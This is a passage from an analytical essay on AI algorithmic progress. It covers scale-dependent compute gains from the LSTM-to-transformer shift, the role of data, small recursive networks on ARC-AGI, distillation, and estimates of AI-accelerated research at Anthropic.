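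The Chinchilla formula can be used to check the 2024 study's estimate. Its exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly loss falls as the amount of data grows. $\beta$ is around 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the study's fit. The estimated rate of progress has $\beta$ in its denominator, so on a first pass Whitfill finds that the study overstated the rate about ninefold. Taken literally, this would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years and reduce the total gain from 22,000-fold to roughly threefold.

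That correction is probably too large, since controlled experiments have found that the switch to transformers alone gave more than a threefold gain. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument and notes that the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also run the other way if the companies with the most data also have the best engineers. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year could be estimated as 93 percent or 16.5 percent, depending on the direction of the bias. The correction is therefore stronger evidence that the original estimate is fragile than for any particular new estimate.

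All these estimates also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every training run, whether the run costs $100 or $100 million. This assumption matters most for compact designs.

### How a gain can grow with compute

Compute-equivalent gain can be defined for two algorithms at a single compute budget, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extend it to a function of the budget. If the old algorithm needs compute $C$ to reach some loss and the new one needs $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$. An algorithm that always halves the compute needed has $f(C) = 2$ at every budget. When an improvement is scale-dependent, $f(C)$ rises with $C$.

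Scaling laws make this second case quite natural. Suppose that, above the floor that no amount of training removes, the old algorithm's loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new one's is $bC^{-\beta}$. (Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the effect of compute, not of model size or data as in the Chinchilla formula.) The two losses match when

$$b\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-\beta} = aC^{-\alpha}$$

Solving for the gain gives

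$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is constant. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, the gain grows with $C$ as long as both power laws hold.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues supply numbers for a real case. The old algorithm is the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The new one is the transformer, which can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. The fits gave $a = 39.7$ and $\alpha = 0.067$ for the LSTM, and $b = 86.2$ and $\beta = 0.093$ for a modern transformer. Put into the formula, these values give $f(C) \approx 0.00024\,C^{0.28}$:

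| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

Every row uses the same two algorithms, the LSTM and the transformer. A hundred times more compute makes the transformer's advantage about 3.6 times larger. If compute budgets grow every year, comparing the newest models with an LSTM will make algorithms appear to be improving steadily, even if nobody has invented a new one.

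The advantage also shrinks as compute decreases. If the two fitted curves held far below the range of the experiments, they would cross near 10¹³ FLOP, and the LSTM would be better below that point.

### What the controlled experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a modern system at a time with an older version. They used a transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss after each change.

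Most of the changes made little difference. Different schedules for shrinking the training steps differed by less than 5 percent. A newer activation function, the fixed function inside each layer, improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17. The old method of representing word order needed 1.44 times as much compute as newer ones. A better method of adjusting the weights gave a factor of 1.67. The largest single gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the operation that keeps the numbers inside the network from growing too large or too small.

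The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying the gains from four of the changes gives a modern transformer 3.55 times as efficient as a 2017-style one, but the measured figure was 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. This is probably because the parts of each design suit one another, so swapping in a single old part reduces efficiency more than going back to the complete old design.

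Even with generous allowances for improvements the group didn't test, the total gain is far below 22,000. Published work suggests a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which is roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

The group found the explanation by repeating the comparison at different sizes. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) separately for each family. The modern and 2017-style transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, so the later refinements gave about the same small gain at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly. Its compute disadvantage was 7.9-fold at the loss used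 in the ablations, 29-fold at a lower loss, and about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets, according to the fitted curves.

The group identified one other scale-dependent change, which involved no new architecture. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws implied that developers should spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. The Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that they should increase the training data about as fast as the model size. If the Chinchilla formula is right, following the older advice wasted little compute at the sizes OpenAI had tested, but increasingly more at larger sizes. Correcting it improves efficiency by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but about 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023.

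At that 2023 budget, the reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Gain | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 advice on size and data | 352 | Yes |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7 | Yes |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | Assumed not to |
| Total | 3,360 | |

The product differs slightly from the total because of rounding. The first two changes account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the factors multiply. On these figures, an LSTM would have needed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2017-style transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The estimate of 22,000 is still about 6.5 times the 3,360. Better data, many small improvements, or errors in either estimate might explain the difference.

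### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights and saw about 40 tokens per weight, so its training took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. Epoch AI describes extrapolating this far as heroic and notes that the pattern of scale dependence might change at larger sizes.

The total gain is also sensitive to small errors in the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction and kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The total is therefore very uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it, so the finding that a few changes dominate is more robust.

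The slopes depend on how well the experimenters tuned the older system, the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings can matter a lot. Experts long believed that transformers needed a particular method of adjusting their weights, until a 2025 study found that a simpler method worked nearly as well with the right settings. Better settings might also help large LSTMs, which would reduce the transformer's advantage.

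The reconstruction also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and stops in 2023. It leaves out the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models. Epoch AI credits an early form of this training with a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Nobody has cleanly measured how that gain varies with compute, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that it probably grows with compute too, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes.

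Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, also makes a good case that the reconstruction understates how much the gains depend on scale. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many alternative blocks of weights for each token, so it can hold more knowledge without doing more arithmetic. The reconstruction gives this design a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two papers, one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but both papers find that the advantage over an ordinary transformer keeps growing with compute. If so, an even larger share of past progress depended on large compute budgets.

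Because gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models trained on growing budgets, which they assume are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The models' efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't improve relative to a transformer. A company could therefore report rapid progress over an old algorithm for as long as its budget grew, without finding a better algorithm than the one it already had.

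### How much came from better data

Better algorithms and better training text can both lower the compute a model needs, and most estimates from published models can't separate their effects. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that compute doesn't explain.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the latest from scrapes of the whole web that a trained filter had cleaned. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text and scored them on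 ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is 44-fold.

This experiment used about fifty times more compute than the largest of the MIT group's transformers, but it was still small. It also left out expert-written and synthetic data, on which the companies now spend heavily. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little room for useless text. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps at low compute but does harm at high compute. Better data may therefore be an exception to the general pattern, with the largest benefits at small scale. This would help people build better small models of the existing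 kind, but it doesn't bring a new design any closer.

The estimates so far differ by a factor of almost 40:

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data at a fixed 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction as budgets grew, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of published models | About 3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of published models | About 6 |
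| Epoch AI | All stages of training, a personal guess | About 10 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | About 60 |

The figures measure different things, so they don't really conflict. The lowest comes from the one experiment that held compute fixed, and the highest include the most sources of improvement besides the learning algorithm. The figures at the top of the table are the most relevant to a compact design.

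### GPT-2 for 73 dollars

One well-documented case, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, shows how these sources of improvement combine. This small open-source language model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts its training cost at $73, for three hours on a machine with eight H100 chips. He estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. By these figures, the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years.

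It would be easy to read this as a 600-fold improvement in algorithms. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests a different breakdown:

$$\underbrace{6}_{\text{cheaper hardware}} \times \underbrace{5}_{\text{learning algorithm}} \times \underbrace{2.5}_{\text{fitting the code to the chips}} \times \underbrace{8}_{\text{better data}} = 600$$

These factors are Byrnes's guesses, chosen to show that the total is consistent with a modest role for the learning algorithm. But the large share for data fits what Patel and Han later found, and a fivefold gain from the learning algorithm in seven years is only about 26 percent a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, but attributes all of it to algorithmic progress.

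Byrnes relies heavily on the MIT experiments and extends them to the present with rough allowances for newer inventions. The conclusion is that, apart from the transformer itself and the settings that make it work well, better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. Byrnes counts several other kinds of progress separately. Some inventions let models handle much longer texts. Engineers keep adapting the software to new chips, which saves a lot of money but has a ceiling, because no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip. Developers have also improved the data and added abilities, such as extended reasoning, that are hard to express as a saving in compute. (The cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen quickly as well, which Byrnes attributes mainly to small models that learn from larger ones.)

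This puts Byrnes at odds with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that AI companies regularly discover "compute multipliers", most of them small but a few as large as 10x. A 2020 paper by Amodei's team had estimated the yearly efficiency gain at about 1.68x, and Amodei guessed that it was now "maybe ~4x/year". Byrnes takes this to imply a gain of at least 3,000x over seven years, which he cannot reconcile with how little the transformer has changed.

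Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60 percent of the time, then buys many more, and the extra communication between them lowers this to 40 percent. Its engineers rewrite the software and get back to 60 percent. This makes training 1.5 times as efficient, and Amodei might count it as a multiplier. But the company now has more chips running at the same efficiency as before, so multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5 would count the same gain twice. Published figures support the idea that such work keeps efficiency from falling rather than raising it. A commenter on the essay listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that achieved between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' peak speed, with no clear upward trend.

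Amodei's estimate is more defensible as a statement about one year. Several commenters pointed out that Amodei was guessing the rate "today". A faster recent rate is plausible, since the companies now employ far more researchers. The total of 3,000 is Byrnes's inference, not Amodei's. Commenters also objected that the MIT group tested only a few of the dozens of inventions in recent models. In response, Byrnes raised the estimate for the learning algorithm from 3–5 to 10, and admits having no experience training LLMs. Amodei has seen internal results that nobody outside Anthropic can check. Still, none of the public experiments shows anything like a fourfold yearly gain from the learning algorithm alone at a fixed budget.

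### What this means for a compact design

Byrnes's guess at the compute needed for human-level AI is nearly 400,000 times smaller than the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. If compute requirements kept falling tenfold a year, ordinary progress would close that gap in less than six years. At threefold a year, it would take about twelve. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law would give. At that pace, closing the gap would take more than 40 years. These figures aren't forecasts, but they show how much the time depends on the rate, and someone with a small, fixed budget can't count on the rate for companies whose budgets grow fivefold a year.

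There is some evidence that a single insight can matter more than years of refinement. In the reconstruction, replacing the LSTM with the transformer produced 72 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. But the transformer's advantage was modest on one computer and enormous in a data center, so it made large training runs more attractive. To displace large networks, a compact design would need a very large gain with little compute, and nothing in these studies comes close to that.

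Such a gain should also be relatively easy to notice. A machine with eight H100s can perform 10¹⁹ FLOP in about an hour, so an inexpensive experiment would reveal an algorithm that was a thousand times better at that size. Many people run experiments like this, and they have reported gains of a few times at most. This is decent evidence that no small change to the transformer would produce a compact design.

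The abundance of improvements that favor large budgets is weaker evidence about designs less like today's, partly because of what researchers have been looking for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found so many of these improvements because budgets were growing. Researchers had good reason to look for methods that would suit the next, bigger training run, and less reason to look for ones that would excel on a single machine. If so, the pattern reflects their incentives as well as the nature of learning algorithms.

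More importantly, the experiments all compare similar algorithms. LSTMs and transformers are both neural networks that learn to predict the next token by making small adjustments to their weights. Even $f(C)$ has a value only when both algorithms can reach the same result on the same test. The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects would not learn mainly by imitating text. An early version might be bad at predicting the next word of a web page but learn other things very quickly, and comparing losses would not measure that faster learning.

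Byrnes expects a new paradigm for other reasons, and uses past LLM progress to judge what would happen after somebody found one. If years of work on the transformer have brought only a tenfold gain, then researchers probably get close to the limit of any one approach fairly soon after finding it. A compact design might also need little refinement after its discovery, which fits Byrnes's expectation of a sudden takeoff. Byrnes doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence. It also applies only if such a design exists, and the slow progress of LLM algorithms gives no reason to think that one does.

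## Experiments in which small systems match large ones

The experiments described so far compared different ways of building the same kind of language model. Other researchers have built small systems for particular tasks and reported that they match or beat LLMs thousands of times their size. The best-known results came in 2025, when networks with a few million weights outscored several leading LLMs on logic puzzles. LLMs have since scored far higher than those networks on the main test. Some newer results are stronger, but many of the small systems either perform only one task or owe much of their ability to a large model.

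### A network that corrects its own draft

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of colored grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

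*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore laboratory Sapient, introduced a network of the same name (HRM) with 27 million weights. Its division into a fast part and a slow part was inspired by the brain. A few months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced both parts with a single two-layer network of 5 to 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which scored higher than HRM.

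An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, so a single wrong digit can spoil a whole Sudoku. TRM drafts the complete grid and then keeps correcting it. It works with three blocks of numbers, which hold the puzzle $x$, the current answer $y$ and a scratchpad $z$. The network $f$ updates the scratchpad $n$ times and then updates the answer once:

$$z \leftarrow f(x+y+z)\quad (n \text{ times}), \qquad y \leftarrow f(y+z)$$

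For Sudoku, $n$ is six, so each round applies the network seven times. A pass consists of three rounds, or 21 applications, and the program makes 16 passes, or 336 applications in all. During training, the program scores the draft and adjusts the weights after every pass, then starts the next pass from the same draft. The network learns to improve whatever draft it has, including a bad one.

The Sudoku and maze tests each came with only 1,000 training puzzles, though the program multiplied them by shuffling the Sudokus and by rotating and flipping the mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives these scores, in percent:

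| System | Weights | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a single pass | 27 million | 0 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| o3-mini-high (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | 0 | 0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Undisclosed | – | – | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7 | 16.0 |

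Grok 4 was already well ahead on ARC-AGI, so TRM never held the overall lead there. o3-mini's zeros on Sudoku are also less serious than they look, because an LLM that is allowed to run code can write a short conventional program that solves any Sudoku in a fraction of a second with no training. TRM's skills don't carry over between kinds of puzzle, so each kind needs its own training run, and the version of TRM that did best on Sudoku scored zero on mazes.

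A model with few weights can still take a lot of computation to train. The ARC-AGI training took about three days on four H100 chips. Even at a tenth of the chips' peak speed, that comes to about 10²⁰ FLOP, which is several times what OpenAI used to train GPT-1 but only a ten-millionth of the training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

### Where the gain came from

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried to find out which part of HRM mattered. It first ran HRM on puzzles it keeps off the internet. HRM scored 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1, where Sapient had reported 41 percent on public puzzles. The drop on ARC-AGI-1 was fairly large, but a system that had merely overfitted the public puzzles would have done much worse.

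The foundation then replaced HRM's two-part network with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning. The repeated passes mattered far more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one still beat one trained with a single pass by more than 15 points.

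To solve a puzzle, HRM receives only the new grid and the puzzle's ID number, not the example pairs, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that number. Its training data therefore has to include the examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from the training data in an ablation, the score fell only from 41 to 31 percent, which shows that most of HRM's ability came from training on the particular puzzles on the test.

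TRM depends on the ID numbers in the same way. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM solved no puzzles when given a blank or random ID. It also reports that nearly 11 points of TRM's score came from solving up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. HRM and TRM need another training run before they can attempt an unfamiliar puzzle, whereas an LLM can attempt one immediately from its prompt.

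A cheaper experiment suggests that even the repeated passes are optional. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one gaming card and matched TRM's score on the public puzzles. The run took very roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP. The transformer predicts the grids token by token, like an LLM. It also trains on the examples from the test puzzles and learns a separate label for each puzzle, which seems to be the main thing it shares with HRM and TRM. This technique is useful, and anyone with a gaming PC can use it, but it isn't a new principle of intelligence.

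### How the scores stand in late 2026

Several groups have improved on TRM. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged the answer and the scratchpad into one block of numbers, some of which change quickly and others slowly. The program reads the answer only from the slow ones. This network solves about 91 percent of the hard Sudokus with the usual 16 passes and 96.7 percent with 64. It scores 50.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related network with only 2 million weights.

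Glass and colleagues also found an error in TRM's maze training. The code rotated or flipped each maze together with its solution. But a maze can have several equally short paths, and the transformed path often wasn't the one the test would count as correct. Recomputing the paths raised TRM's score from 85.3 to 94.5 percent, about the same as the new design's, without any change to the network.

Large models have improved much faster on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in July. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, places a system in small interactive worlds without stating the rules or the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it in September, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 percent under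 the same standard conditions, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

The foundation's annual contest provides a better case for small systems than HRM or TRM do. Entries have to run offline on the contest's hardware, so they can't call a model in a data center. ARC Prize reported that the best 2025 entry scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, at about 20 cents a puzzle. In 2026, by Faisal's account, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent, and three other teams passed 85 percent. Chen's score and Claude Opus 5's come from different sets of hidden puzzles, so the small difference between them means little, but a system on modest hardware now does about as well on this test as an LLM in a data center.

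A system that runs offline may still depend on large models. The 2025 winners started from a four-billion-weight LLM in Alibaba's Qwen family and trained it on puzzles that other LLMs had helped to write. A 76-million-weight model that Faisal mentions only briefly may be more relevant to compact designs. It was trained from scratch and scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, about four times the best TRM-style score above and higher than the winning score a year earlier. "From scratch" describes only the weights, however, so if LLMs wrote some of its training puzzles, the model still learned from those LLMs.

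### Learning more from a fixed set of words

Language requires much more knowledge of the world than puzzles do. In the BabyLM contests, which began in 2023, entrants train the best language model they can on 10 million or 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. The 2023 winner, from the University of Oslo, was a modified BERT, a kind of network that learns by filling in missing words. On the organizers' average score, it beat Llama 2, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

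Many of the tests behind the average were about grammar, such as choosing the correct one of two nearly identical sentences. Llama 2 still did better on tasks that required understanding a passage. The Oslo model also couldn't write a program or explain how a vaccine works. A hundred million words seem to be enough to learn most of English grammar, but they don't contain most of the knowledge stored in an LLM.

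The winning entries used less text but went over it many times, so they didn't save compute in the same way. When the organizers analyzed the 2024 entries, they found that those with more training compute generally scored higher. In 2025 they limited entrants to ten readings of the text. Many entrants had tried starting with easy sentences and moving on to harder ones, which seems the most childlike approach, but it mostly failed.

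In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. Ordinary training soon overfits when it repeats so little text. To counter this, they used a penalty on large weights about 30 times stronger than usual and averaged the predictions of many separately trained models. They estimated that the two methods together needed about a fifth as much data as a standard recipe. This is a useful gain, but it closes only a little of the gap in data efficiency between LLMs and people, and it takes much more computation.

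### Programs in place of networks

Case and Danger present AlexNot, a system with no neural networks, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. For each ARC-AGI puzzle, AlexNot searches for a short program that turns every example input grid into its output grid. Its evolutionary search alters the more promising programs and keeps the best results, favoring programs that compress the examples well. Pattern detectors for basic concepts guide where it looks first. People can read all of its reasoning.

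AlexNot scores 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor for each. Case and Danger estimate that this costs less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle, over 5,000 times less than the 2025 contest winner. They also combined AlexNot with that winner, and together the two reached 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. The two systems evidently solve different puzzles, which is a good argument for hybrids.

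Of the systems in this section, AlexNot is the most similar to the program in the basement in cost and legibility. But its designers had to supply basic concepts that an LLM learns from data. They also built a second version of AlexNot to apply the same approach to a different problem, discovering the equations behind a series of measurements. They present AlexNot as a demonstration that symbolic search deserves a larger role, but don't recommend a return to AI without neural networks.

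Other designs fall between a search program and a network. CompressARC, which won third place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards, is a tiny network that starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solves 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2. SOAR, which won second place, reached 52 percent on ARC-AGI-1 by having an LLM write candidate programs and then training the LLM on its own attempts. SOAR gains a lot from search but still needs the LLM.

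Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses some of its actions to reduce its uncertainty. In 2025 Conor Heins and colleagues at the company VERSES used it to build a game-playing agent called AXIOM, which learned simple arcade-style games within 10,000 moves and had far fewer parameters than the neural networks they compared it with. AXIOM is built to assume that a scene consists of separate objects that follow simple paths and sometimes collide. This assumption suits the ten games in the test, which the team designed itself. Written documents don't have that structure, and nobody has shown what AXIOM's approach could do with them.

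### Cheap models that learned from expensive ones

Small models that are good at many things do exist, and people run them on laptops and phones. Most of the best ones got there with the help of distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a large "teacher". In ordinary training, the student would learn only which token came next. In the original form of distillation, it learns to match the probability $p_T(v)$ that the teacher gives to every possible token $v$, by minimizing

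$$L = -\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where $p_S(v)$ is the student's own probability. This gives the student much more information per token. If the next word is "sofa", for instance, the teacher's probabilities also show that "couch" would have been nearly as good and "sulfur" absurd. Companies often use a simpler form, in which the teacher writes out answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text.

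In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. One copy learned to reason by trial and error, through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the first copy scored 47 percent and the second about 73 percent. The small model was therefore large enough to reason at the higher level, but it had much more trouble learning to do so without the larger model's examples.

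Anyone who counts only the student's training compute will underestimate the compute behind its abilities, because the teacher had to be trained first, though one teacher can serve many students. Falling prices are also poor evidence that small models are independent rivals to large ones. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

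To isolate the part that came from better algorithms, the group looked only at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the hardware. For those models the price of a given science score fell 4.6-fold a year, and hardware of a given performance became about 30 percent cheaper:

$$4.6 \times 0.7 \approx 3.2$$

This leaves a gain of about threefold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation, better data and mixture-of-experts designs as algorithmic progress, but they don't estimate distillation's share, so we can't tell from the threefold figure alone how many cheap models were distilled from expensive ones.

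Their other results do fit that explanation. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models with the highest science scores and only 1.7-fold for those with the lowest, and the group suggests heavier use of distillation as one possible reason. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. New abilities tend to appear first in expensive models and later in cheaper ones. If companies stopped training expensive models, the cheap ones would probably improve more slowly.

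### The missing result

Very small systems can perform some narrow tasks without any help from a large model. A network with a few million weights can solve hard Sudokus, and a search program with no neural network can find the rules of some puzzles that no LLM could solve a few years ago. Chess programs showed the same thing long ago, but the range of such tasks is wider than many people expected.

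Breadth is harder to get from a small system. The broadest TRM-style network so far is one that Glass and colleagues trained on six kinds of pencil puzzle at once. It averaged 82 percent, but all six kinds use a ten-by-ten grid and have exact rules. Limited storage is part of the difficulty. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight, so 7 million weights could hold less than 2 megabytes. Small improvements to TRM therefore can't give it breadth, but a compact design could still achieve it with a large memory or by looking facts up.

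The case for compact designs would be much stronger if somebody trained a small system from scratch, without any large model's outputs, and it matched large models across many unrelated tasks. A single set of weights would have to do well at, say, science questions, programming, translation and unfamiliar games, without being redesigned for each. Training on text from before 2022 would avoid the LLM output that is common in later web pages. None of the systems described here meets these conditions, and nanochat, which does train cheaply from scratch, matches only GPT-2.

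A less demanding result would also matter, because Byrnes expects brain-like AI to start out as a fast learner without much knowledge. Suppose a system not derived from an LLM could work out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's worlds as quickly as a person, then do the same in a completely different setting, such as a new programming language or a real robot. It might know far less than Claude or GPT-6, but it would have the ability that has been hardest to train into large networks.

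## What AI-driven research has found so far

Nobody has built a small system that learns quickly across many fields. LLMs now write code and suggest and run experiments at the leading AI companies, so one of them could discover a compact design that replaces large trained networks. Almost all of their known contributions to AI are refinements of existing methods, but in mathematics they have found ideas that experts missed for decades.

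### How much of the research AI does

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, its staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

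The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it.

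A new training method could produce a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for giving AI most of the credit today. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look likely. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's private estimate in August was just under two, so METR's conclusion was at least close to the company's.

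In September Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how employees did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude was counted as leading when it did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. It led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

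This measures who does the work, as graded by Claude, and doesn't show which tasks made the models better. OpenAI's published figures are even less direct evidence of results. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that the top tenth of AI users by usage among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during one summer.

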